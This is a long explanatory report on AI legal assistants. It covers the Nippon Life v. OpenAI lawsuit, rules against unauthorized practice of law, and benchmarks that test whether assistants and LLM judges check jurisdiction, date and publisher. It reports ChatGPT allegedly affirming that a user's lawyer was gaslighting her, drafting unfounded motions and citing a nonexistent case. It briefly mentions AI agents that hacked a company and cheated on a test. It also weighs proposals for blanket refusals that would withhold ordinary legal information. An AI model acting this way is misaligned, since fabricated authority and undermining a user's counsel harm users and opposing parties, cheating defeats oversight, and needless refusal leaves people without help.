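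An assistant can correctly state the law in the user's jurisdiction without giving legal advice, so the restrictions on unauthorized advice don't penalise accuracy. They do make it riskier to explain what that law means for the user, which is often what the user wants to know.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A federal court in Chicago is considering whether OpenAI practised law through ChatGPT. Press counts of the court filings in the dispute differ, so the figures here come from Nippon Life's complaint, filed on 4 March 2026, which gives one side's account.

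Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021, after deciding she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued in December 2022. The two sides settled on 2 January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she couldn't bring it again.

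A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. The lawyer replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT concluded that the lawyer was. She dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

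ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion for a woman under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b), which lets a court reopen a case on six grounds. One argument, based on Rule 60(b)(3), was that her own lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. That paragraph covers misconduct by "an opposing party", so it didn't fit her facts, even though the rule was real, current and from the right jurisdiction. The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, finding that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the lawsuit.

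By then she had already sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to that case. The insurer counts these filings:

- In the first case, after the motion to reopen, she filed 21 motions, one subpoena, and eight notices and statements.
- In the second case, from March 2025 to March 2026, she filed 44 motions and similar papers, along with 14 requests that the court accept certain facts without proof. One document is on both lists, so there were 57 in all.

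One request cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina, but no such decision exists at that citation. When Nippon Life's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case, it summarised the decision and gave the same volume, page and year. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real case of that name in 2011, also about arbitration, so the model may have attached a false citation to the real case.

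The insurer says it spent about $300,000 responding to all this. It wants that money back, plus $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. On 15 May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all three of the insurer's claims.

| Claim | What Nippon Life alleges | OpenAI's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally led Dela Torre to break it | ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the necessary knowledge or intent |
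| Abuse of process | She used the courts to harass the insurer, and OpenAI helped her | She chose what to argue, and the judge in her cases could deal with it |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI gave advice and drafted court papers without a licence | ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill |

OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The Attorney Act does let people conduct their own cases, but Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that the exemption protects people who represent themselves, not those who help them. Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help as ChatGPT would clearly have broken the law.

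OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "helpful tool" that improves access to justice while denying that it has any legal skill. Kalish finds these positions hard to reconcile. In its reply, Nippon Life shifted its focus from the chatbot to the company, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew about the chats because it monitors them. Nippon Life also cited OpenAI's description of AI agents that hacked into another company, in which OpenAI described the model as "knowing" facts and deliberately cheating on a test.

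Nippon Life has a good answer to the argument that ChatGPT isn't a person, because the defendant is OpenAI, and Illinois law generally allows "person" in a statute to include a company. The interference claim looks weaker because automated monitoring of millions of chats doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement, and an account of how agents behaved in a hacking incident is weak evidence about this conversation. The National Law Review notes that the abuse-of-process claim doesn't require the court to decide whether an AI can practise law, so that claim could survive even if the licensing claim fails.

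Past decisions don't settle whether software can practise law. The bankruptcy case suggests that a company can practise law through its software. But in 2015, another federal appeals court reasoned that a task a machine could do entirely by itself is not legal practice under North Carolina law. That case was about a lawyer's right to overtime pay for reviewing documents. Neither decision binds a court applying Illinois law.

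Nippon Life pleaded only the Attorney Act. Kalish calls the 1917 corporation statute the obvious fit, since it bans companies from providing legal services. A claim under that statute would largely avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a person. It might not reach the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, because the statute at least partly exempts non-profit corporations. The other defendant, OpenAI Group, operates ChatGPT and is a for-profit company.

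Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the insurer should have treated ChatGPT as a defective product. On this view, a system crosses the line when it gives a tailored conclusion about one person's legal situation, as ChatGPT did when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong. A court would ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with a reasonable alternative design. No court had applied product liability to generative AI in this way when the article appeared.

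The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish's article came out. A ruling on OpenAI's motion would decide only whether the claims can go forward, and the court could dismiss the licensing claim without defining legal advice.

The facts differ considerably from those in the deposit question. An assistant could have told Dela Torre that Rule 60(b) lists six grounds and that the misconduct ground covers misconduct by the opposing party. That would have been information, and it would have supported what her lawyer had said. Nippon Life complains that ChatGPT went further, allegedly judging her lawyer's motives and writing the motions.

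### A regulator's order, a bill and a free-speech case

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It wasn't a law firm, so advertising rules for lawyers didn't cover it, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead used its power over deceptive business practices. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check the results. An order that became final in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. Such orders normally last 20 years.

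The FTC did not have to decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. A Chicago law firm had raised that question in a separate suit, but a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the suit in November 2023 because the firm couldn't show that DoNotPay had injured it. Nippon Life has a much stronger case for injury because of its legal bills.

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would go further than the FTC's order. It covers chatbots even if they don't claim to be licensed professionals, although its sponsors present it as a ban on those that do. A company would be liable if its chatbot gave a "substantive response" that would count as unauthorized practice if a human gave it, even if the company told users they were talking to a machine. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, an article on Legal.io, explains that users could sue for damages. The bill was pending in spring 2026. If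 it doesn't pass by the end of the year, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, it will have to start again in January.

If New York enacted the bill, much would depend on whether courts distinguished between selecting a rule and applying it. A court that did would let a chatbot tell the Buffalo tenant about the 14 days. But a cautious company might block the question for users in New York rather than wait for a ruling.

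Upsolve, a non-profit that helps people in debt, has challenged New York's rules against unauthorized legal advice as a violation of free speech. It wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to give free advice on filling in the one-page form people use to answer a debt collection lawsuit. People who don't answer usually lose automatically. In May 2022 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing its rules against the programme.

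An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025. The trial judge had treated the rules as targeting what the volunteers said, and American courts rarely uphold such restrictions. The appeals court decided that the rules are content-neutral, so New York faces an easier test. It must show that the rules serve an important interest and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. The case went back to the trial judge to apply that test, and Upsolve no longer has the order's protection while it continues.

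Even a win for Upsolve might not help an AI developer much, because Upsolve's programme uses trained volunteers, deals with one form and charges no fee. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech and, if so, whose speech it is.

### Protection from bad help, and the cost of having none

In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court said the licensing law protected litigants against "the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Someone who takes bad legal advice may lose a claim, a home or the right to stay in a country, and often can't tell that the advice is bad before acting on it. A licensed lawyer has passed an exam, owes duties to the client and can lose the licence.

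A lawyer also has to keep a client's secrets, but a chatbot's operator generally doesn't. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether an opponent can demand a person's AI conversations. According to Stanford Law School's article, a judge in New York held that a criminal defendant's documents from the consumer version of Claude had no protection. On the same day, a judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman representing herself, reasoning that an AI is a tool, so she hadn't disclosed her strategy to another person. Given these different outcomes, users can't be sure whether a court would protect their own conversations.

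Bad legal help also harms people other than the person who asked for it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns businesses to expect frivolous or defective lawsuits like the ones Nippon Life describes. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. AI-written text doesn't necessarily make a filing bad, so the figure doesn't show how many cases are frivolous.

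But for most people with legal problems, a lawyer isn't a realistic alternative to a chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. If a state bars an assistant from explaining a tenant's legal position to her, she may turn to Reddit or do nothing.

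The profession's motives for restricting who can practise law have also been mixed, since a rule that protects the public can protect lawyers' fees too. Before the Civil War, some states let almost anyone practise. New Hampshire opened legal practice to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 opened it to every voter. Kalish traces how corporations later began to do legal work and compete with lawyers, who were then organising into bar associations.

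Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. Dela Torre already had a lawyer's advice, which a judge's ruling later supported, and according to Nippon Life, the chatbot persuaded her to abandon it. A tenant with no lawyer has no such advice to abandon. A rule on AI could therefore be strict about contradicting a user's lawyer or drafting court papers, and lenient about explaining deadlines and free services.

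### What the developers' own policies say

In early November 2025, news sites and social media posts wrongly reported that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal and medical advice. On 29 October OpenAI had published a new usage policy, which sets rules for customers but doesn't determine how the model answers. The policy prohibits providing "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed and that ChatGPT would go on helping people understand legal and health information.

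It is somewhat unclear whom the policy covers. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* repeats a summary by the legal news service Law360, according to which people may not use ChatGPT for legal advice unless a professional is involved. Read literally, that summary would cover the tenant with the missing deposit. But the policy prohibits the "provision" of advice, which fits a company that sells ChatGPT's answers to tenants better than a tenant who asks for herself.

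Other developers put the responsibility on different people. Under Anthropic's policy in late 2025, businesses that used Claude to give consumers legal guidance had to have a qualified professional review the output and had to disclose that they used AI. The rule didn't apply to individuals asking Claude about their own problems. Google told users not to rely on its AI services for legal advice and prohibited misleading claims of legal expertise.

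Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI's terms allowed people to use ChatGPT for legal advice until October 2025. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI's policies had restricted tailored legal advice in some form since 2023, although by early 2025 the restriction applied to businesses building on its models. (Stanford Law School's article dates the change a year too early, to October 2024.)

Lawyers disagree about what the 2025 change proves. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law*, one lawyer says it could help Nippon Life by suggesting that OpenAI knew of a problem and should have acted sooner. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* considers whether it is an admission or a defence. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later precaution as proof of earlier fault, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make improvements, so the change may help Nippon Life's case less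 than the company hopes.

### Whether the rules make answers vague

A developer worried about unauthorized practice of law has a reason to prefer vague answers, because it could be sued over a specific answer but hardly over one that tells the user to see a lawyer. Under the earlier rule for when to ask where the user is, this legal risk counts against asking, so the assistant would ask less often.

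It is harder to show that this has happened. Many of the chatbot answers that Ryan and Hardie collected were too generic to be useful, but the questions concerned English problems, and English law doesn't reserve legal advice to lawyers. The companies may have applied American caution everywhere, or the models may simply have been weak. Nippon Life's allegations also suggest that the law had little effect on ChatGPT, which seems to have drafted motions freely in a state with a broad ban.

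Public bodies seem more cautious. Alaska's AVA works within the same limit as court clerks, so a general chatbot without that limit may give a grieving family more specific help than the court's own tool, but from less reliable sources.

Some proposals would make vague answers more common. Stanford Law School's article recommends that developers program systems to refuse to give any tailored legal conclusions, with no user override, and to disclose what they don't know about the jurisdiction and the case. The disclosure would help the tenant, but the refusal could hurt her, depending on how a developer defined "tailored". For example, a filter that blocked any sentence containing "your landlord" would stop an assistant from telling her which deadline applies.

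Conditional answers avoid much of the problem. The assistant could write, "In New York, a landlord who doesn't provide an itemized statement within 14 days loses the right to keep any of the deposit. If you moved out on 1 November and received nothing by the 15th, that rule may apply. Some homes, such as assisted living, are exempt." The tenant gets the rule, the facts it depends on and the main exception, and she decides whether the rule applies to her. A strict court might still treat this as legal advice, since she has already told the assistant when she moved out. Even so, the conditional wording helps accuracy because it lets her correct a wrong assumption.

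### What disclaimers change

Most assistants add a line such as "This is not legal advice". In Texas, whether a product is lawful can depend on such a notice. The Illinois statutes make no exception for products that carry one, and a court there would probably consider what the assistant did rather than how it labelled the answer. A disclaimer also doesn't excuse a deceptive advertisement, and New York's bill would expressly prevent companies from using one as a defence.

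OpenAI points out that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. That agreement may help OpenAI if a user sues, but it gives little protection against Nippon Life's claims because the insurer never agreed to those terms. According to Stanford Law School's article, a manufacturer can't use a disclaimer to escape liability for a dangerous design, and such notices merely shift the blame to users.

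Disclaimers probably do little to change what users do, since people in experiments by Schneiders and colleagues were no more careful when they knew that advice came from ChatGPT. The warning on New York City's MyCity chatbot also contradicted the chatbot's purpose of answering questions about city rules. A warning like that gives readers little help because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike.

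A legislature that likes the Texas approach could require a more detailed notice, exempting software only if each answer states the place and date it covers, links to the law it relies on and mentions any free official service. The developer would get the same legal protection, and a tenant in Buffalo who received the Texas deadline might notice the error.

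## Testing whether an assistant checks place, date and publisher

A high score on a list of legal questions doesn't show that an assistant checked anything. If 60 of 100 deposit questions come from California, an assistant that tells everybody "21 days" scores 60% without finding out where anyone lives. If every question concerns current law, an assistant that always uses the newest text can score 100% without comparing two dates.

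These shortcuts can be exposed with a matched control, a test item that differs from another in only one respect, so the tester can trace any change in the result to that difference. For example, a tester asks how long a landlord has to return the deposit on a flat in Buffalo, then asks the same question about Houston. The right answers are 14 and 30 days. Over 50 such pairs, an assistant that always says 14 days gets half of the answers right but never gets both answers in a pair right.

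Wang and Suresh used the same idea when they changed only the language of their prompts.

### Catching errors without checking dates

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built a matched test for dates to see whether LLM judges notice when an answer cites a document that has been replaced. A developer can use these judges to review an assistant's answers before the user sees them.

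The documents were internet standards instead of statutes. Their publisher keeps an exact index of which standard replaced which and when, so the researchers could take 48 replacements and the right verdicts from it. Every question asked which document specified a subject on a given date, and every answer cited one document. Each replacement produced the first three items in the table, and a similar pair of standards supplied the fourth. The last column gives a legal parallel, using Germany's rule on objecting to an eviction, which changed in January 2025.

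| Item | What the answer cites | Right verdict | Legal parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A standard, on a date after its replacement | Flag | The handwriting rule, for an objection in February 2025 |
| Control | The new standard, on the same date | Pass | The text-form rule, for an objection in February 2025 |
| Date control | The old standard, on a date before its replacement | Pass | The handwriting rule, for an objection in November 2024 |
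| Decoy | An older standard that a newer one updated but did not replace | Pass | An old act that a newer act amended but did not repeal |

A judge that flags every old citation catches all 48 faults. It also wrongly flags all 48 date controls, because each is the same old citation with an earlier date. In a pilot run, a real model behaved almost exactly like this. The table compares that model with two judges from the main test. All three had both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, without the sentences that mentioned the replacement.

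| Judge | Faults caught, of 48 | Date controls wrongly flagged, of 48 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every old citation (hypothetical) | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 3 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 43 |

The difference in the last column shows that Qwen wasn't checking dates, although it scored almost as well as Gemini and better than Claude on catches. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, including one of a judge passing a correct answer, reduced Qwen's false alarms from 43 to 5.

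Shah and colleagues also made the judges give a reason, and counted a catch only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced the cited one. This mattered most for correct answers. With both texts, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but none of its objections were about whether the standard was current. Counting every objection would have made Gemini look wrong about dates nearly half the time.

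### What a gap in the record does

In the next part of the test, the judges also received a line from an amendment record giving the cited standard's status. When the record was correct, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. This result is weak evidence of the judges' ability, because ordinary software can look up a replacement without a language model.

The researchers then removed half of the links from the record. For the 24 replacements whose link was missing, the record now listed the old standard as "in force". The judges still had both texts, which had been enough for most of them to spot most of these faults. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

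| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the damaged record than with no record. The judges also gave little sign that anything was wrong. Gemini passed all 23 of the faulty answers it missed without comment, and GPT-5.5 did the same with all 15 of its misses. When the researchers removed a second random set of links, half of which were also in the first set, all four judges again caught fewer faults and no new ones.

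The wording "no replacement recorded" was true but didn't restore the lost catches, so a developer can't solve the problem just by making the record's statements literally correct.

A warning that the record omitted some replacements worked much better for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the damaged record and no warning, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini wrongly flagged any of the 48 decoys. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged 8 and Gemini flagged 6, the same numbers as with no record. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two against each other.

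A judge could reasonably trust the record, since nothing in the original prompt suggested that it had gaps. The researchers also tried letting the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so on 14 of the 24 faults, while the other three judges each did so on three or fewer. For Gemini, at least, the original form was part of the reason it had not reported conflicts.

For law, the closest parallel is the UK legislation site, where a new amendment can go unlisted for weeks. During that time, a judge that reads the site's record may pass an outdated citation even if it has also been given the amending act. A possible safeguard is to run the judge twice, with and without the record. If only the run without the record flags the citation, the system can search for an amending law before it answers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the decoys show that it would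 sometimes trigger a needless search.

The results might not carry over fully to statutes. The judges saw abstracts instead of full texts, and in every fault a whole document had been replaced, whereas a legislature often changes one sentence. A new standard also tends to repeat its predecessor's title and abstract, and the judges seem to have used that resemblance as a clue. Among the 15 replacements with a different title, GPT-5.5 caught 13 from the texts, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. A replacement statute can also have a different title, as when China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes. The sample is also small, with 36 distinct gaps over both rounds.

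(An AI assistant from the developer of Claude wrote the test software and drafted the paper, although all the judges received the same items.)

### Matching each rule to its place

*CrossLex* uses matched problems to test place, keeping the facts the same and changing the law between China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

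The benchmark covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. The researchers wrote seven versions of the facts for each issue, 385 in total, and turned them into 6,149 questions. To confuse the assistant, they wrote wrong options that reversed the correct result, attributed one place's rule to another, or applied a rule too broadly.

There are three tasks. In the first, the question names one place and the model must pick the right conclusion. In the second, it must pick the option that gives the right conclusions for all three places. In the third, it must match each place to a conclusion from a pool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. An answer to the third task is correct only if all three matches are right. The last column scores the laws cited in the first task, counting both wrong and missing citations as errors.

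| Model | One named place | Right set for all three | Match each place | Citations, one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 |

The scores in the first two columns are high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had to agree on the answer before a question went to the legal reviewers. This filter likely removed questions that confuse current models.

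The low scores for matching are harder to interpret. If a model confused two places, it would usually still get the third one right. Claude's errors fit that pattern, since its separate scores for each place suggest that it got more than half of the individual matches right in the items it failed. GPT-5.6 and Gemini got fewer than one in ten right in the items they failed. That looks more like trouble with the answer format than confusion between two legal systems, although the published scores aren't enough to tell.

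The citation scores are more worrying for the public. GPT-5.6 nearly always picked the right conclusion for a named place, but often cited the wrong law or left out a necessary one. Giving models legal texts from a search produced only limited gains on a combined score for answers and citations. The benchmark always names the places, so it doesn't test whether an assistant would notice that a user hadn't named one.

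### What kinds of claims lack support

Open-ended answers can fail in more ways than multiple-choice ones. *CANLEGALRAGBENCH* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that search Canadian court decisions and write an answer from them. A language model wrote its 532 questions from real cases, half in the style of a layperson and half in the style of a lawyer. Law students and a paralegal supplied the reference answers.

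The researchers split each generated answer into claims and had a model check each one against the retrieved decisions. Between 20% and 29% of the claims had no support, depending on the system and on whether it had to find the relevant decisions itself.

An unsupported claim can still be true, so the researchers examined 25 from each of two systems by hand. One system, built on Gemma, had received the right decisions. About 58% of its unsupported claims were hallucinations, and the rest were valid background or concluding remarks. The other, built on Gemini, had to find the decisions first. About 40% of its unsupported claims were hallucinations, and the rest combined several passages in ways the automatic check missed. The hallucinations included misapplied legal tests, claims credited to the wrong decision, and confusion between "shall not" and "may not".

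The researchers estimate from these figures that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations. The lower figure is 40% of the smallest share of unsupported claims, and the upper figure comes from counting every unsupported claim in the worst system as false. The range is wide because it is based on only 50 claims, but it shows why a developer shouldn't report the share of unsupported claims as an error rate.

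Everyday wording also made the search harder. One person asked what would happen to an ex who kept coming back into the house after the police had told them to stay away. Two systems retrieved a case about police officers who entered a murder suspect's trailer. Both involve police and an unwelcome entry, but in the case it was the police who entered. Before the researchers added refinements such as a second ranking step, every search method did better on questions worded the way a lawyer would word them.

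Zhao and colleagues write that their evaluation largely ignored whether a decision was still relevant and how much weight the court's decisions carry, so a system could do well on this benchmark by citing an old decision from a minor tribunal. Prior and colleagues test dates directly, as does LexKairos, but no benchmark described here tests place, date, authority and publisher together.

### Swapping the publisher's name

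Matching can also test whether an assistant checks the publisher. A tester gives the assistant the same passage three times, labelled once as a court's page, once as a legal aid page and once as a law firm's page. Since only the label changes, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the label.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with legal pages. In the closest study, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting versions of a fact about an invented person, building or product. They attributed each version to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. Because everything was invented, the models couldn't answer from memory.

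The researchers first measured how likely the model was to choose version A when neither version had a source. They then added the sources and measured again:

preference = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources.

If labelling version A as a government page raises the probability that the model chooses it from 50% to 80%, the preference is 30 percentage points. Every conflict was run in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

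Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. But when two social media accounts each gave the same version in a separate table, all the models preferred that version to the government's. The two tables shifted the result by an average of 34 points, and showing one account's table twice shifted it by 30. Naming both accounts above a single table shifted it by only 6 points, so the repeated text mattered much more than the number of sources.

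*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that two LLM judges run on the researchers' own computers accepted more false claims about invented people when the number of reports rose from one to three. Adding a note that all the reports came from one source made no difference to these two judges, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account. Law firms can spread the same wording across several sites, so a publisher test should include copies.

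A tester also can't rely on asking a model which publisher it favors. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Their models are fairly old, and the facts were things like birth dates. A government agency is a natural authority on a birth date, but a legal version of the test has to allow for cases where a law firm is right about a deadline and a court's guide is out of date.

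### A worked example with invented counts

Suppose a tester writes 50 conflicts about deposit deadlines in invented towns. In each, passage X gives one deadline and passage Y another. The tester presents every conflict in three versions:

- In the first, X is the court's page and Y is a law firm's.
- In the second, the labels change places but the passages stay the same.
- In the third, X is again the court's page, but its last review was in 2019. The firm's page quotes an amendment from 2025 that the tester has made part of the town's law, so the firm is right.

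Half of the prompts put the court's page first. **The counts below are invented**, to illustrate how to read such a test.

| Invented assistant | Follows the court, first version | Follows the court, labels swapped | Follows the outdated court page | Tells the user that the pages disagree (first two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 8 of 100 |
| B | 47 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 6 of 100 |
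| C | 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 83 of 100 |

A tester who ran only the first version would rank B highest. The swap shows that B prefers passage X almost regardless of who published it, perhaps because X is clearer. A follows the court's label even when the court's page is out of date. Like the judge that flags every old citation, it applies a rule of thumb without checking. C follows the court when nothing suggests that the court is wrong, follows the firm when the firm has the newer law, and usually tells the user about the conflict.

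The same method can test whether the label changes the suggested next step, which a publisher's interest is more likely to affect than the deadline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant gives the same deadline under all three labels but suggests hiring a lawyer in 9 of 50 answers when the text is labelled "court" and in 21 of 50 when it is labelled "law firm". The text is the same, so the label has changed the advice. Models' answers also vary between runs, so the tester should first run the court label twice. If those two runs differ by 3 answers, a gap of 3 between labels is not evidence that the label matters.

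The tester can't use labels to check for omissions, and instead needs two copies of an injury firm's page, only one of which mentions the free claims service. An assistant that tells the passenger about the service only after reading that copy isn't looking for options that the other copy leaves out.

### Whether an LLM judge can do the marking

These tests produce thousands of answers, and having lawyers mark them is slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues' experts took more than an hour per question to check the decisions that three search systems had retrieved. Most benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, and how well it marks depends on the kind of answer.

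*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human marks on 861 legal exam questions with reference answers and on 276 prompts based on 56 Chinese court judgments. The latter required the model to argue for or against the court's view of an issue. Agreement was measured by correlation (*r*), where 1 means that the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.91 for the exam answers and 0.31 for the real cases.

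The second figure comes from only 10 prompts, although 28 models answered each. The two lawyers who marked the cases also agreed with each other only moderately, which explains part of the gap. After the researchers averaged each model's marks, the correlation for cases rose to 0.70. So the judge could rank models roughly, but its mark for a single answer was a poor guide to what a lawyer would think of it.

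The judge was a version of GPT-5.5. On the case prompts, it gave its highest average, 92.8 out of 100, to GPT-5.5 High. The lawyers gave that model an average of 77.9, which put it ninth. The averages cover different numbers of prompts, so they don't prove that the judge favours related models, but a developer would be wise to choose a judge from another company.

Scores also depend on the marking instructions. The judge gave the same 200 answers an average of 76.8 with an early checklist, 56.3 with a strict version and 71.3 with the final version. One of the lawyers gave them 75.5. A developer who reports a score of 77% should therefore say which instructions the judge used.

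*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) shows which way an AI judge can err. The study used questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, with the agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o marked answers as correct or incorrect, and so did two of the researchers. The table gives the percentage of answers in each group.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
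|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers, but it marked only 62% of answers correct, while the humans marked 72% correct. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted, often because the official reply was short and the model had given more detail. A legal assistant should not be penalised for such detail. If the reference answer is "30 days", a Texas answer that adds the forwarding-address requirement is better, but a judge like this might fail it.

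Judges do better with narrow questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a judge checked whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. It agreed with a three-person legal team in 91% of cases. The team agreed every time it reported a bad citation, so its only errors were bad citations it missed. Of 5,140 citations from 15 models, the judge found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to the wrong law and 1.6% pointed to law that doesn't exist. A test that looks only for invented law would miss nearly all of these errors.

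### Whether scores predict help for real people

A test can have reliable marks and still measure the wrong thing. Across the 28 models that Han and colleagues tested, exam and case scores correlated at 0.82, so a model that does well in exams will probably do fairly well on case arguments too. But neither task resembles answering a tenant's question, because both supply the facts that matter, and the case prompts also told models not to add any.

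*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the questions people ask. It includes 60 public consultations based on Chinese cases, in which the user is vague or upset, or leaves out something important. Some users also misname the legal problem, such as by calling it "fraud" when the law treats it as illegal fundraising. Legal experts listed the missing facts that would decide each case, and a model earned marks by asking for them.

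GPT-5.2 scored highest on these consultations, with 79.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 78.7% and Qwen3-Max with 75.8%. GPT-4o managed 47.9%. Models often wrote fluently but asked about side issues, or failed to connect events to their legal consequences. (Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen didn't come first.)

The choice of judge mattered a great deal here. Before the main test, the researchers compared three candidates with legal experts:

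| Judge | Correlation with experts, case analysis | Correlation with experts, consultations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.81 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.1 was as good as Gemini at marking case analysis but much worse at marking consultations. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI judge that passed one comparison with experts will pass another. The consultation sample may have been very small, since the researchers took at least 10% of the questions in each area and there were only 60 consultations.

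Sometimes the assistant itself lacks a document that decides the case. Chae and colleagues tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions that needed two linked provisions. With both provisions, Qwen3-32B answered 86% correctly and GPT-4o 85%. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the right answer was that the question couldn't be answered. Qwen3-32B chose it 54% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. Extra training on legal texts made the Qwen models more accurate with both provisions but less likely to say when one was missing. Those models are old, but the result still shows why both conditions need testing, since a developer who tested only with both provisions would have seen the gain in accuracy and missed the drawback.

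None of these benchmarks followed a person with a legal problem, so they can't show whether a tenant got her deposit back or even understood which deadline applied to her. A high score is some evidence that an assistant could help, and a low score on follow-up questions is a good reason to expect harm, but only a study with users can measure actual help or harm.

### A protocol for testing a legal-information assistant

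The procedure below combines the parts of these studies that worked. A developer or consumer group could run it for one country and a few common problems, such as deposits, dismissals and debts.

1. **Start from real enquiries.** A legal aid office or court help desk can supply the questions, with names removed. Keep the spelling, the anger and the wrong legal terms.

2. **Leave out facts on purpose.** For each problem, write one version with all the facts and others that each lack one deciding fact, such as the state, the date the tenant moved out or the type of tenancy. The complete version is the matched control. An assistant that asks where the flat is after the user has said "Houston" isn't checking, because it asks everybody.

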